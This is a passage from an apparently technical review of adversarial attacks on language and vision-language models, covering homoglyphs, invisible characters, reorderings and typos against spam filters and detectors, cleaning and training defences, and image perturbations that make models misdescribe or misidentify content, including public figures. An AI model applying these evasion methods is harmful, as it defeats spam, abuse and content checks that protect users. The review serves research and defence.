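A model learns what a token means only from texts that contain it. Each token's vector starts out random, and training adjusts it when the token appears. If a token never appears, its vector stays close to meaningless, and the later layers aren't trained to respond to it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains how such tokens can enter a vocabulary. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller collection of text than the model's training data, so a token may be common enough to enter the vocabulary but hardly occur in training.

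This is a very clear case of thin coverage, but homoglyphs fit that description only loosely. The Cyrillic "а" is one of the most common letters in Russian and appears millions of times in a multilingual model's training data, but rarely between a Latin "p" and a Latin "y". The gap in coverage is usually the combination of characters, so a list of rare characters would not reveal it.

Several results support the blind-spot explanation, including how little searching the attacks needed. When Boucher made adversarial examples by hand, the first or second random placement often worked, particularly against classifiers, whereas random noise barely affects an image classifier. If almost any change of a certain kind causes errors, the model probably cannot handle that kind of input, and there is less need to suppose that the attack found a special direction.

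*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports on a detector of machine-written text built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. As the study replaced more characters with homoglyphs, the detector caught fewer of the texts:

| Characters replaced | Average number of swaps per text | Texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 14.6 | 87% |
| 10% | 29.7 | 68% |
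| 20% | 60.2 | 59% |
| 30% | 89.3 | 59% |

The study's explanation is that homoglyphs turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones, which the detector's learned statistics don't cover. The detection rate levelled off at 59%. The last 29 swaps didn't change it, and the detector still gave the right answer for most of the texts. This looks like what Biggio and colleagues noticed in 2013, that a model's output far from its training data is unpredictable rather than reliably wrong.

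Other findings point to causes besides thin training coverage. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used Boucher and colleagues' method against a system that checks claims against written evidence. The search often altered the words that mattered most to the claim, such as names and main verbs. If a name becomes "unknown", the model no longer receives the name, and training on more "unknown" tokens would not recover it. The tokenizer's vocabulary causes this failure. If the model receives rare tokens instead, it still has the information and could in principle learn to use it.

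Reorderings and deletions fit the idea of a blind spot least well. The program that returned account number 4321 correctly translated the familiar characters it received, but they formed a different sentence from the one on the screen. Boucher argues that reordering attacks would work even on a tokenizer that had properly learned every control character, because the rest of the text would still arrive in the wrong order.

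Three of the systems were immune to invisible characters. Boucher and colleagues think it more likely that the tokenizers discarded the characters than that the training data contained them. Two of the three systems, BERT and DistilBERT, are closely related models, which fits that explanation. The immunity is therefore weak evidence that training on such characters protects a model.

*Text Processing Like Humans Do*, a 2019 study of look-alike characters, uses "blind spot" in yet another sense. It attributes the weakness to models having no built-in notion of what a character looks like. Nothing in the numbers for the two letters "a" indicates that they have the same shape. On this view, examples of altered text can at best teach a model the resemblance one pair of characters at a time.

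Mostly indirect evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that thin coverage in the training data explains much of the harm from homoglyphs and invisible characters when the tokenizer passes them to the model. Boucher argues, but does not show experimentally, that adding these characters to the vocabulary would not be enough because their tokens would still differ from commonly seen training data.

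### Synonyms and typing errors

Other attacks change the visible text. Some exploit much the same weakness as homoglyphs by adding typos, which a reader can easily correct but which turn a familiar word into an unfamiliar string. Others replace words with synonyms. The synonyms are usually words the model has seen many times, so rare tokens cannot explain why these attacks work.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked whether the second kind produces adversarial examples. They list four constraints that an attack may have to meet, depending on its purpose: keeping the meaning, being grammatical, staying close to the original in spelling, and not looking tampered with. A change that keeps the meaning can still change the correct label, as when "why" is replaced with "wherefore" in a task that distinguishes modern English from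 the English of Shakespeare's time.

Morris and colleagues examined two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Both replace words with others that have nearby vectors until the classifier changes its answer, and both had high reported success rates. The researchers asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. The changes also introduced grammatical errors in 38% of cases.

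The examples change the meaning more than the averages suggest. In a film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack. But someone who calls a film baffling and sappy probably did not enjoy it, so the classifier may well have been right.

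Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search method but required replacement words to be closer in meaning, the whole sentence to stay closer to the original, and the result to pass a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Training a model on the original attack's examples had lowered its accuracy, but training on the stricter attack's examples did not, as one would expect if many of the original examples had wrong labels.

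Most, but not all, of the reported weakness to synonyms therefore came from a loose definition of a successful attack. In one example that passed the stricter rules, changing "film" to "films" in a negative review made a BERT-based classifier label the review positive. Both words are common, and the sentence still means almost the same thing. This example is closer to an adversarial image than an attack that uses unknown characters is, because the model errs on familiar input.

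Attacks on character codes largely avoid the problem that Morris and colleagues found, since the reader sees the same words in the same order. On the sentence-pair task, Boucher and colleagues found that their attacks, with ten changes, succeeded about as often as five earlier attacks that altered the visible text. If they had counted only successes that kept the meaning, the comparison would probably have favoured the invisible changes.

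### Stripping out invisible characters

A developer can also clean the text before the model reads it. This can remove some changes completely because character codes are discrete, whereas no simple filter can restore the original pixels of an altered image. Cleaning is difficult, however, because nearly every suspicious character also has legitimate uses.

The simplest cleaning step, deleting invisible characters, stops any attack that depends on the deleted characters but leaves homoglyphs untouched. It also requires a complete list of invisible characters. Pajola and Conti worked from 24, whereas Li and colleagues later found 130 that left no visible trace in their tests. Large companies have had incomplete lists too. In Boucher's experiments, Google's search engine handled two common invisible characters almost perfectly but failed every time with a third.

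Deleting invisible characters can damage Persian text. Persian letters join to their neighbours, and writers use an invisible character called the zero-width non-joiner to separate certain parts of a word, such as the prefix "mi-" in present-tense verbs, from the rest. Without it, the letters run together. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues note in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) that this character and its opposite, the zero-width joiner, also affect how letters combine in many scripts of South and South-East Asia.

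Emoji also depend on the joiner. The face with spiral eyes is made of a face with crossed-out eyes, a joiner and a dizzy symbol. Di Cristofaro explains that software displays the parts separately if it cannot show the combination, and the same happens when a cleaning program removes the joiner. A woman juggling combines a juggler, a skin tone and a female sign. A cleaned message may therefore contain several symbols that its author never typed.

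Flagging unusual characters instead of deleting them can cause false alarms, because such characters often turn up by accident. In April 2025 the education company Rumi noticed that two OpenAI models were putting narrow no-break spaces into long answers. Some people took them for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training.

For control characters that change text direction, Boucher recommends working out the order in which the text would appear and giving the model the text in that order. A program should do this only where someone has overridden the normal direction, because files store ordinary Hebrew and Arabic in reading order, the order models learn from. Rearranging that text to match the screen from left to right would reverse it.

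### Normalisation and tables of look-alikes

Unicode normalisation replaces characters that the standard treats as equivalent with one agreed form. The milder version, NFC, unifies different ways of storing the same character, such as "é" as a single code or as "e" followed by an accent. It removes almost none of the changes an attacker would make. The stronger version, NFKC, also replaces variants such as the wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting and the styled letters used in mathematics.

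NFKC normalization can change a text's meaning, because it turns "10²" into "102" and ℝ, the symbol for the real numbers, into a plain R. It also doesn't replace the Cyrillic "а" with the Latin "a" it resembles, because Unicode defines them as different letters.

Catching that letter requires a table of look-alikes. Unicode publishes one that maps each listed character to a common stand-in, so strings that look alike become identical. Nemecek and colleagues used this table to study watermarks that hide a signal in text using the same characters attackers use. They report that a character in English text has about 27 possible forms on average (a geometric mean that counts the character itself). Many of these are styled letters that a reader would notice or that NFKC would remove. With only the characters that Unicode accepts in names such as web addresses, the average falls to about 2.7.

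In some scripts the average is below 2. Part of the difference is real, because Unicode includes many variants of Latin letters and very few of most South Asian ones. Part of it comes from the hand-compiled table, which has sparse coverage of Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indic characters. A defence that relies on the table will miss anything the table omits.

The table causes a different problem where it is complete. It maps the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a", so a program that applied it to a Russian sentence would put Latin letters into ordinary Russian words and create the mix of alphabets that confuses models. Unicode designed the table to catch fake web addresses by comparing names, not to rewrite prose.

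A gentler rule changes only words that mix scripts. Multilingual people often mix languages within a sentence but seldom mix alphabets within a word. Boucher suggests finding each word's main script and replacing only the letters that come from another. This repairs "paypal" and leaves Russian text unchanged. It misses look-alikes within one script, such as "l", "1" and "I", which scammers used in 2000 to imitate PayPal's web address. It would also miss a word written entirely in look-alikes from one other alphabet. Some languages routinely mix scripts within a word. The usual Japanese word for a T-shirt, "Tシャツ", starts with a Latin letter, so a strict version of the rule would damage it.

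Deleting mixed words would be worse, because an attacker could then remove a word by changing one letter. Nemecek and colleagues found that combining the table with the other cleaning steps removed the hidden signal in all 40 language varieties they studied. Thorough cleaning is therefore possible for known characters, but it causes all of the damage described above.

### Reading the text as a picture

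The most general remedy is to render the text as an image and convert it back to text with optical character recognition (OCR). The model then receives what a person would see, and nobody has to list the suspicious characters.

Boucher and colleagues tried this on the 500 sentences that they had altered in each of the four ways to attack the French translation model. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. The OCR program sometimes misread homoglyphs, which often differ a little in shape from the usual letters. It also misread some ordinary text, which lowered the BLEU scores of unaltered sentences by 6.2%. Better OCR would reduce this loss, but drawing and reading every input would still take computation.

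The experiment used English text in one font, and the researchers had tuned the OCR program for it. A real service would need fonts and accurate OCR for every script its users write in, and the program might drop or misread emoji. OCR is also a form of computer vision, so an attacker who cannot hide anything in the character codes can try to mislead the OCR program instead.

How much the damage from cleaning matters depends on what the system does with the text. A spam filter or abuse detector can classify a cleaned copy and deliver the original message, so a broken emoji or a badly joined Persian verb matters only if it changes the classification. A translator or writing assistant returns text to the user, so the damage may appear in its output.

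## How far training protects against altered characters

A developer can try to protect a text model, as with an image classifier, by adding altered examples to its training data. But there are many ways to alter text, and nobody is likely to think of them all. The value of this training therefore depends on whether a model trained on some alterations also resists others.

### Spam filters before any special training

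In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman and colleagues (September 2026) tested this on filters for spam text messages. They first measured how well existing filters catch unaltered spam, using three phone apps, three online services and 11 open models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. All of them missed more than 5% of it. The online services did worst. One caught 15% of spam, another 31%, and the third 83%, but the third also flagged 65% of legitimate messages.

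The researchers then altered spam messages in nine ways and tested them on the apps and the seven most accurate open models. Six alterations were visible, such as a space inside a word, two swapped letters, or "0" in place of "o". The other three were the invisible characters, homoglyphs and reorderings that Boucher and colleagues had studied. To check whether these three would survive delivery, the researchers sent ten messages of each kind to an Android phone and an iPhone. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact, but the sender's messaging app corrupted the reorderings. The check used one SIM card in one country, so other networks might treat the characters differently.

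| Detector | Unaltered spam caught | With visible alterations | With invisible characters | With homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best phone app | 89.6% | 47–73% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Open model based on RoBERTa | 99.7% | 59–94% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Open model based on DistilBERT | 97.7% | 66–95% | 91.3% | 31.9% |
| Open model based on a very small BERT | 78.3% | 80–89% | 55.6% | 70.9% |

The RoBERTa model's fall from 99.7% to 17.6% is the largest, but its starting figure is doubtful. The same model caught only 68.2% of the 5,000 spam messages in the full test set. The paper reports that the altered messages came from a random sample of that set, but it doesn't explain the difference.

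The RoBERTa and DistilBERT models may have responded so differently to invisible characters because of their tokenizers. RoBERTa's tokenizer starts from bytes and keeps every character, but Boucher and colleagues suspected that DistilBERT's discards the invisible ones. This explanation fits the results only loosely, because two models based on BERT, whose tokenizer is similar to DistilBERT's, lost around 20 points.

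### Training on two alterations and withholding seven

Salman and colleagues also trained a small BERT model on about 57,000 messages, then made two hardened versions by adding altered spam to the training data. The first was trained on all nine alterations, and the second on only two: inserted letters and invisible characters. The table gives the share of altered spam that each version caught. The gap is the first version's share minus the second's, in percentage points.

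| Alteration | Ordinary training | Trained on two | Trained on all nine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter (trained on) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.2 |
| Invisible characters (trained on) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% | −4.1 |
| Space inside a word | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 2.3 |
| Deleted letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 0.2 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 0.3 |
| Keyboard look-alike, such as "0" for "o" | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% | −0.3 |
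| Word replaced by a similar one | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% | −0.3 |
| Reordering | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% | 4.0 |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% | 19.8 |

The researchers conclude that protection carries over almost completely within a family of alterations but drops sharply for changes of character code. They put the five withheld visible alterations in the same family as inserted letters, and the gap for those five was at most 2.3 points. Homoglyphs and reorderings formed the other family, but only homoglyphs showed the sharp drop, since the gap for reorderings was only 4.0 points.

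The evidence for carry-over within a family is weaker than it looks because the ordinary model already caught at least 94% of spam with visible alterations, which left little for training to improve. Detection improved most for homoglyphs, rising by 38.4 points although training included no homoglyphs. This was about two-thirds of the improvement from training on all nine alterations, so protection carried over to a different family, but incompletely, and homoglyphs still had the largest remaining gap.

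The researchers think homoglyphs were the exception because they use character codes from other alphabets, whereas the model trained on inserted Latin letters. It also trained on invisible characters, whose codes are unfamiliar too, but this may have helped little. The ordinary model caught 94.9% of spam containing invisible characters, probably because its tokenizer discards most of them. If so, those training examples were much like ordinary messages once tokenized, and the model may have had almost no training on unfamiliar codes before the homoglyph test.

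It is also unclear what the model learned from the altered messages, because the researchers altered only spam. A model can do well on such data by treating strange spelling as a sign of spam, without recovering the original words. This would help explain why training on inserted letters raised detection of homoglyphs so much. Testing this explanation would require legitimate messages with the same alterations, which the experiment did not include.

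### When one vote is enough

Salman and colleagues' other defence was to combine several detectors, in the hope that an altered message that fooled one would not fool them all. This worked only when a single vote was enough to flag a message. With seven of the researchers' own detectors, that rule caught 85.0% of spam with homoglyphs, compared with 17.6% when a majority had to agree and 2.0% when all seven did.

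A message that any one detector can flag is also more likely to be flagged by mistake.

| Detectors, any one of which can flag a message | Spam with homoglyphs caught | Legitimate messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three open models | 45.2% | 0.8% |
| Seven open models | 83.4% | 13.9% |
| Three of the researchers' own | 83.4% | 2.9% |
| The same three, with BERT trained on two alterations | 88.6% | 2.9% |
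| Seven of the researchers' own | 85.0% | 11.4% |

These false alarms matter more in practice than in the test, where half of the messages were spam. Suppose only 50 of every 1,000 messages are spam. The single BERT model trained on all nine alterations would catch about 49 of them and wrongly flag about 8 legitimate messages. The fourth combination in the table would catch nearly all 50 and wrongly flag 28, and the seven detectors in the last row would wrongly flag 108. A blocked message might be a one-time password for a bank, so the researchers recommend the larger combinations only where a wrongly flagged message does little harm.

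Voting is the worse choice for alterations the developer knows about, because the BERT model trained on all nine alterations caught 99.5% of spam with homoglyphs by itself. Voting is meant for alterations that nobody anticipated. On those, it scored 88.6%, compared with 79.7% for the BERT model trained on two alterations.

Some of that improvement may again come from treating strange text as spam. Five of the researchers' seven detectors each scored exactly the same on invisible characters, homoglyphs and reorderings, as would happen if every altered word became unknown. A sixth, which took part in the vote, scored almost the same on all three, but it caught about 72% of the spam. It may tend to label messages as spam when it recognises few of their words. If so, it would often flag legitimate messages that contain unusual characters, and the false-alarm figures would not show this because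 they cover only ordinary messages.

### A task where suspicion doesn't help

A second experiment with withheld alterations, reported in *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026), used Laya, an open model that reads a text and picks one of several named options, such as "positive", "neutral" or "negative". Khan and P altered texts of every kind, so strange characters gave no clue to the answer and the model had to recover what the text said.

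They trained versions of Laya on different families of altered text and tested them on families withheld from training. One training family was injected sentences, which tell the model what to answer. Another was character noise, a mixture of typing errors, capital letters, Cyrillic look-alikes and invisible characters. A control model was trained on the same number of extra examples, all unaltered. The table gives the control's failures and the change, in percentage points, for three of the trained models.

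| Training | Unseen injected sentences | Unseen Unicode alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| Injected sentences only | −30.0 | −2.2 |
| Character noise only | −4.5 | −3.7 |
| Four families, including both | −30.0 | −3.0 |

A model fails on an injected sentence when it gives the answer specified in the sentence, and on a Unicode alteration when it gets a question wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Training on some injected sentences protected the model against others almost completely, but no training gave much protection against unseen Unicode alterations. Even training on character noise reduced failures on that same noise by only 5.8 percentage points. A similar model without this training lost 19.1% of its correct answers when the noise was added.

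This is much worse than BERT's 99.5% on homoglyphs after training on them. The difference in task is a plausible reason, since a spam filter can learn to treat odd characters as a sign of spam, while Laya has to interpret the text despite them. The amount of training may also matter, since Khan and P added only 761 examples, probably far too few to teach a model what hundreds of unfamiliar character combinations stand for.

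Alterations that produced more extra tokens generally did more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.96 over 16 alterations. Cleaning the text worked far better than training. One cleaning program, written with the withheld families in mind, cut the loss caused by unseen Unicode alterations from 34.9% to 1.5%.

### Language models that read through the noise

Large language models recover altered text much better than these small classifiers, although nobody trained them specifically for it. In 2025, researchers looking for a way to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots added one, two or three invisible characters after every character of the questions in GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems. The table gives the share of problems the models solved.

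| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |

The two DeepSeek entries are the same model with and without a stage of written reasoning before the answer. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 70.6% of the GSM8K problems even with three invisible characters after each visible one, which makes three-quarters of the text noise. GSM8K is so widely used that a model might recognise a problem from a few legible words, but DeepSeek-Reasoner also kept most of its score on programming-contest problems, falling from 60.8 to 52.6 with one invisible character after each visible one. Qwen3-30B fell from 53.2 to 17.2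 on the same problems.

Inserting an invisible character after every letter splits words into single-character tokens and adds meaningless tokens between them. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave models the original text as single-character tokens with nothing added. All but the very small models performed well, so most of the harm must come from the added tokens. Irregular insertions did more damage than regular ones. Qwen3-30B with reasoning solved 57.5% of the problems when exactly one invisible character followed each letter, but 45.7% when the number varied randomly from zero to two.

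Models did better when they first wrote out a clean copy of the problem. With one invisible character after each letter, Llama-3.1-70B solved 10.0% of the problems. Telling it to remove the meaningless characters raised this to 16.2%, and showing it one worked example raised it to 50.8%. The model's parameters did not change, so it already had much of the ability it needed but did not use it.

Models also remove some of the noise without writing anything out. The researchers compared a model's internal activations for the noisy text with those for the clean text and found that the two became less similar as the text went on. A fixed rule for skipping every second token would work equally well throughout a problem, so the models seem to use a less exact method.

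### How a model reads single letters

Two other studies looked at broken-up words without added noise. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three models text split into single-character tokens, which the models' tokenizers never produce for ordinary English. Averaged over 20 tests, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 79.4% and OLMo-2-7B kept 62.0%. On some tasks, models did better when the text was split in an unfamiliar way. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left.

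Models learned to respond sensibly during instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches them to answer requests. Before then, they often understood broken-up text but seemed to treat it as bad spelling and imitate it, with replies such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to examples that separate the request from the answer, which teach a model that it need not copy the request's style. The training that solved the problem therefore contained no broken-up words.

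Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* that models rebuild whole words from the letters. The researchers compared the activations at each layer with the vectors that the model normally uses for whole words, and could identify between 51% and 97% of the original words, depending on the model and test. When they removed the part of the activations that matched each word, starting from an early layer, the model's answers became much worse, which shows that the models use the rebuilt words. Removing it only in late layers had little effect.

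The share of words a model rebuilds does not by itself explain how much accuracy it loses. Qwen2.5-7B rebuilt 51% to 55% of the words and lost between 2 and 9 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B rebuilt 56% to 71% and lost over 30 points. Yang and colleagues could not attribute such differences to any single part of the models' design.

### What this means for the coverage argument

DeepSeek-Reasoner lost only 5.9 points on maths problems with an invisible character after every letter. This is evidence against the simplest coverage argument, which implies that distance from the training data alone causes errors. By any ordinary measure of distance between texts, these problems must be very far from anything in the training data, so if the argument were right, every model in the table should have failed on them.

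This result is compatible with a more careful version of the argument. Although the arrangement is new, models have seen single letters in initials, lists and misspelled words. They may even have trained on whole texts in nearly this form. According to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), Qwen's tokenizer splits nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Armenian, into pieces not much longer than single characters. Qwen could have learned to assemble words from small pieces in these languages and applied that skill to English.

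On this version, training needs to cover the skills that an input requires, but it doesn't need to include similar-looking inputs. That fits Plumb and colleagues' finding that classifiers coped with familiar features in combinations left out of their training. But this version is much harder to test, because nobody can list the skills that a training set teaches. That makes it easy to decide afterwards that training covered whatever the model got right.

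### Typing errors and scrambled text in 2026

Newer models still make mistakes on much milder alterations. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took four sets of questions and, in a tenth of the words, replaced one letter with the character on a neighbouring key. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. It fell further with reasoning switched on, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" made almost no difference to the open models tested this way.

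Zhu and colleagues blame the breaking up of words for the harm that typing errors do, but their evidence is mixed. They gave Llama-3.1-8B maths problems with typing errors and, for comparison, problems padded to the same length with harmless words. The model solved 66.2% of the padded problems and 64.2% of those with wrong-key errors, which fits their account. But it solved 68.2% of those with swapped letters, which broke up words just as much. In their main experiment, the same model solved only 42.0% of problems with swapped letters at the same error rate. This large difference is unexplained, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

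Unlike invisible characters, typing errors can destroy information. The researchers found that damaged numbers accounted for most of the failures on maths problems. A person can tell that "expkains" means "explains", but may have no way to recover a mistyped number.

This difference may explain why GPT-5.4 did well in another test. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes 13 ways of transforming maths problems, several of which scramble the order of letters or the layout of the text. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, though Gemini's score dropped to 65% when the text ran vertically in a winding path. Open models lost much more, especially when a transformation split words into separate letters. A model that works out the pattern can undo many of these transformations exactly, even though they look far stranger than a few typing errors.

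### Text that only the model can read

A model that can read past invisible characters may also be able to read a message written in them. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic could read text that people cannot see. Some could, particularly when they had a tool for running code and an explanation of how the text was hidden. Without either, they almost never did.

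The two companies' models tended to read different kinds of hidden text. Graves suggests that their tokenizers or training data differ, but did not test this. Ignoring invisible characters and reading through them work equally well for a spam filter, since both recover the visible message. But ignoring them is safer for an assistant that reads web pages and emails, because a model that decodes hidden text might act on something its user never saw.

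## Altered images and vision-language models

The language part of a vision-language model receives only the visual tokens that the image encoder and projector make from a picture. If an altered photograph of a dog produces the tokens of a cat, the language model will describe a cat. Its answer can be wrong even if it reasons correctly and accurately reports what the tokens represent.

### Attacking the encoder alone

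An attacker can therefore ignore the language model and aim at the encoder's output, the embedding. Let $E(x)$ be the embedding of image $x$, and let $x_t$ be the target image that the attacker wants $x$ to pass for. The attack searches for

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ D\big(E(x+\delta),\ E(x_t)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two embeddings. Common choices are the mean squared difference and one minus the cosine of the angle between them. An attacker who only wants to spoil the description instead maximises $D(E(x+\delta), E(x))$, the distance from the original's own embedding. As with a classifier, the input gradient shows which pixels to change.

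This objective gives the attacker more freedom than attacking a classifier does. The target can be any picture, not just one label from a list, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask. With CLIP, a widely used family of encoders, the target can even be a phrase. CLIP was trained on captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so an attacker can replace $E(x_t)$ with the phrase's embedding.

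The encoder is also a small part of the system, so the search takes little compute. In the four open models that *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* examines, the encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack that computed gradients through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success, while the attack on the encoder took about 100 seconds.

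The researchers paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random targets and asked each model to describe each altered image in one sentence. A small language model then judged whether the description matched the target (for targeted attacks) or differed from the original description (for untargeted ones). The budgets of 0.05 and 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, are about 13/255 and 51/255.

| Model | Targeted success, 13/255 | Targeted success, 51/255 | Untargeted success, 13/255 |
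|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Making a model's description of an image wrong is much easier than making the model give a particular description, because almost any direction in a high-dimensional space leads away from the original embedding, but few lead to a chosen target. The untargeted results would be more convincing if they were compared with a test using random noise of the same size, because a judge may sometimes call two descriptions of nearly the same picture different.

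The study calls Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust, which seems too generous given that the untargeted attack spoiled the model's descriptions 93% of the time. Quadrupling the targeted attack's budget did not improve its results on this model, so its low success rate may reflect a poorly suited search rather than robustness.

### Replacing one meaning with another

A better-designed attack can replace what a model sees with much smaller changes. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, matched the two pictures token by token. If $v_i(x)$ is the $i$th of the $N$ visual tokens for image $x$, their attack on a single series of tokens is

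$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(v_i(x+\delta),\ v_i(x_t)\big).$$

The $i$th token always comes from the same part of the picture, so each region of the altered image has to resemble the same region of the target. Their main test model, Qwen3-VL, passes visual information to its language model in four such series, and the attack aligned all four.

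They also set a stricter test of success. For each of 469 pairs of photographs, they asked the model in separate conversations what the main object was, whether the target object was present, and whether the original object was present. A replacement counted as complete only if the model named the target, said it was present, and said the original was not.

| Budget | Qwen3-VL confirms the target | Qwen3-VL, complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL confirms the target | Qwen2.5-VL, complete replacement |
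|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

Earlier attacks of this kind had achieved little at 4/255 or below, so the models looked robust at those levels. These results show that the earlier attacks were weak, much as a better attack can lower a classifier's measured robust accuracy.

Two other attacks show why matching every token helps. The first adjusted the pixels until the model named the target when asked for the main object. Its rate of complete replacement levelled off at about 24% for perturbations of 4/255 and above, because the model often still reported the original object when asked about it directly. The second attack changed the encoder's representation as a whole. At 16/255, it made the model deny that the original object was present in 31% of cases, but the model named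 the target in only about 0.5%. Removing the original object and adding the target are therefore separate tasks, and matching every token does both.

When an attack partly succeeds, the model often merges the two pictures into one plausible scene. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar altered a film clip to resemble a video of someone peeling potatoes. In the model's description, the woman and the outdoor setting from the film remained, but the woman was peeling a cylindrical object with a knife. When asked for the main object or activity, the model output "banana", which appeared in neither video. Even complete replacements could keep some of the original scenery, such as the sunlit steps where a dog had been lying.

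Videos needed still smaller changes. At 1/255, where each stored colour value can move by at most one step, the attack completely replaced the content of 35.9% of 128 videos, and the model confirmed the target in 70.3%. The same budget achieved almost no complete replacements on photographs. The reason for the difference is unclear. Sampling more or fewer frames made little difference to the results, so the number of visual tokens does not seem to explain it, but the videos also came from a different collection than the photographs. The researchers fed the altered frames straight to the model and did not test whether one-step changes survive ordinary video compression, which might well erase them.

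These results may not generalize. The attack did not converge on an older model, LLaVA-1.5, within the time allowed, and a single language model judged all the answers without a check against human judgement.

### Hiding one object

An attacker may want to remove an object from a model's description of an image without putting anything in its place. Doing so could also protect privacy, for example by keeping a model from detecting a person in a photograph. The obvious method is to suppress the vectors that come from the object's part of the image, but language models tend to fill the resulting gap with invented objects.

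Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, instead made the encoder's vectors for the object's region resemble those for the background. Their objective has three main parts. The object's vectors must have the same average and spread as the background's, and each must lie close to a weighted average of background vectors. The background's own vectors must stay unchanged to preserve the rest of the description.

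This white-box attack, tested on LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, removed the object from the description in 92% to 98% of ImageNet photographs and 89% to 95% of more crowded scenes from COCO. The new descriptions kept 77% to 86% of the objects in the original ones, compared with 42% to 62% for an earlier attack that suppresses attention to the object's region. A few of the successes may be substitutions, since in one coral-reef scene the model described a sea urchin in place of the hidden object. An object's absence from a description also doesn't prove that the model failed to detect it.

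The evidence that the method prevents invented objects is weaker. Guesmi and Shafique report that 14% to 23% of the objects mentioned were invented, compared with 41% to 58% under the earlier attack. But in 23 of the 24 comparisons they list, the share of objects invented and the share of original objects kept add up to exactly 100%. The definitions do not require this, because the first is a share of the objects in the new description and the second is a share of those in the old one. The two figures may therefore not be independent measurements.

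The stated perturbation budget was 0.2, or 51/255, which would allow very visible changes. But the altered images scored 0.94 to 0.96 on SSIM, where 1 means identical, and their LPIPS distances from the originals were only 0.02 to 0.04, so most of each picture must have changed little. However, because both measures average over the whole image, an obvious change confined to the object's region could still score well.

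### From open encoders to closed models

The attacks described so far need the encoder's parameters, which companies do not publish for models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. An attacker can instead use several open encoders, $E_1, \dots, E_K$, as surrogates and look for one perturbation that works on all of them:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(E_k(x+\delta),\ E_k(x_t)\big).$$

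A perturbation that moves the outputs of several encoders towards the same target is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them, so it is more likely to work on an encoder the attacker has never seen.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, deliberately used only old techniques, PGD and a set of public CLIP models, to find out how little an attacker needs. They took photographs of ten public figures and altered each one towards each of the other nine people, with a budget of 8/255. They then asked four production models who was in each of the 90 resulting images.

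| Model | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
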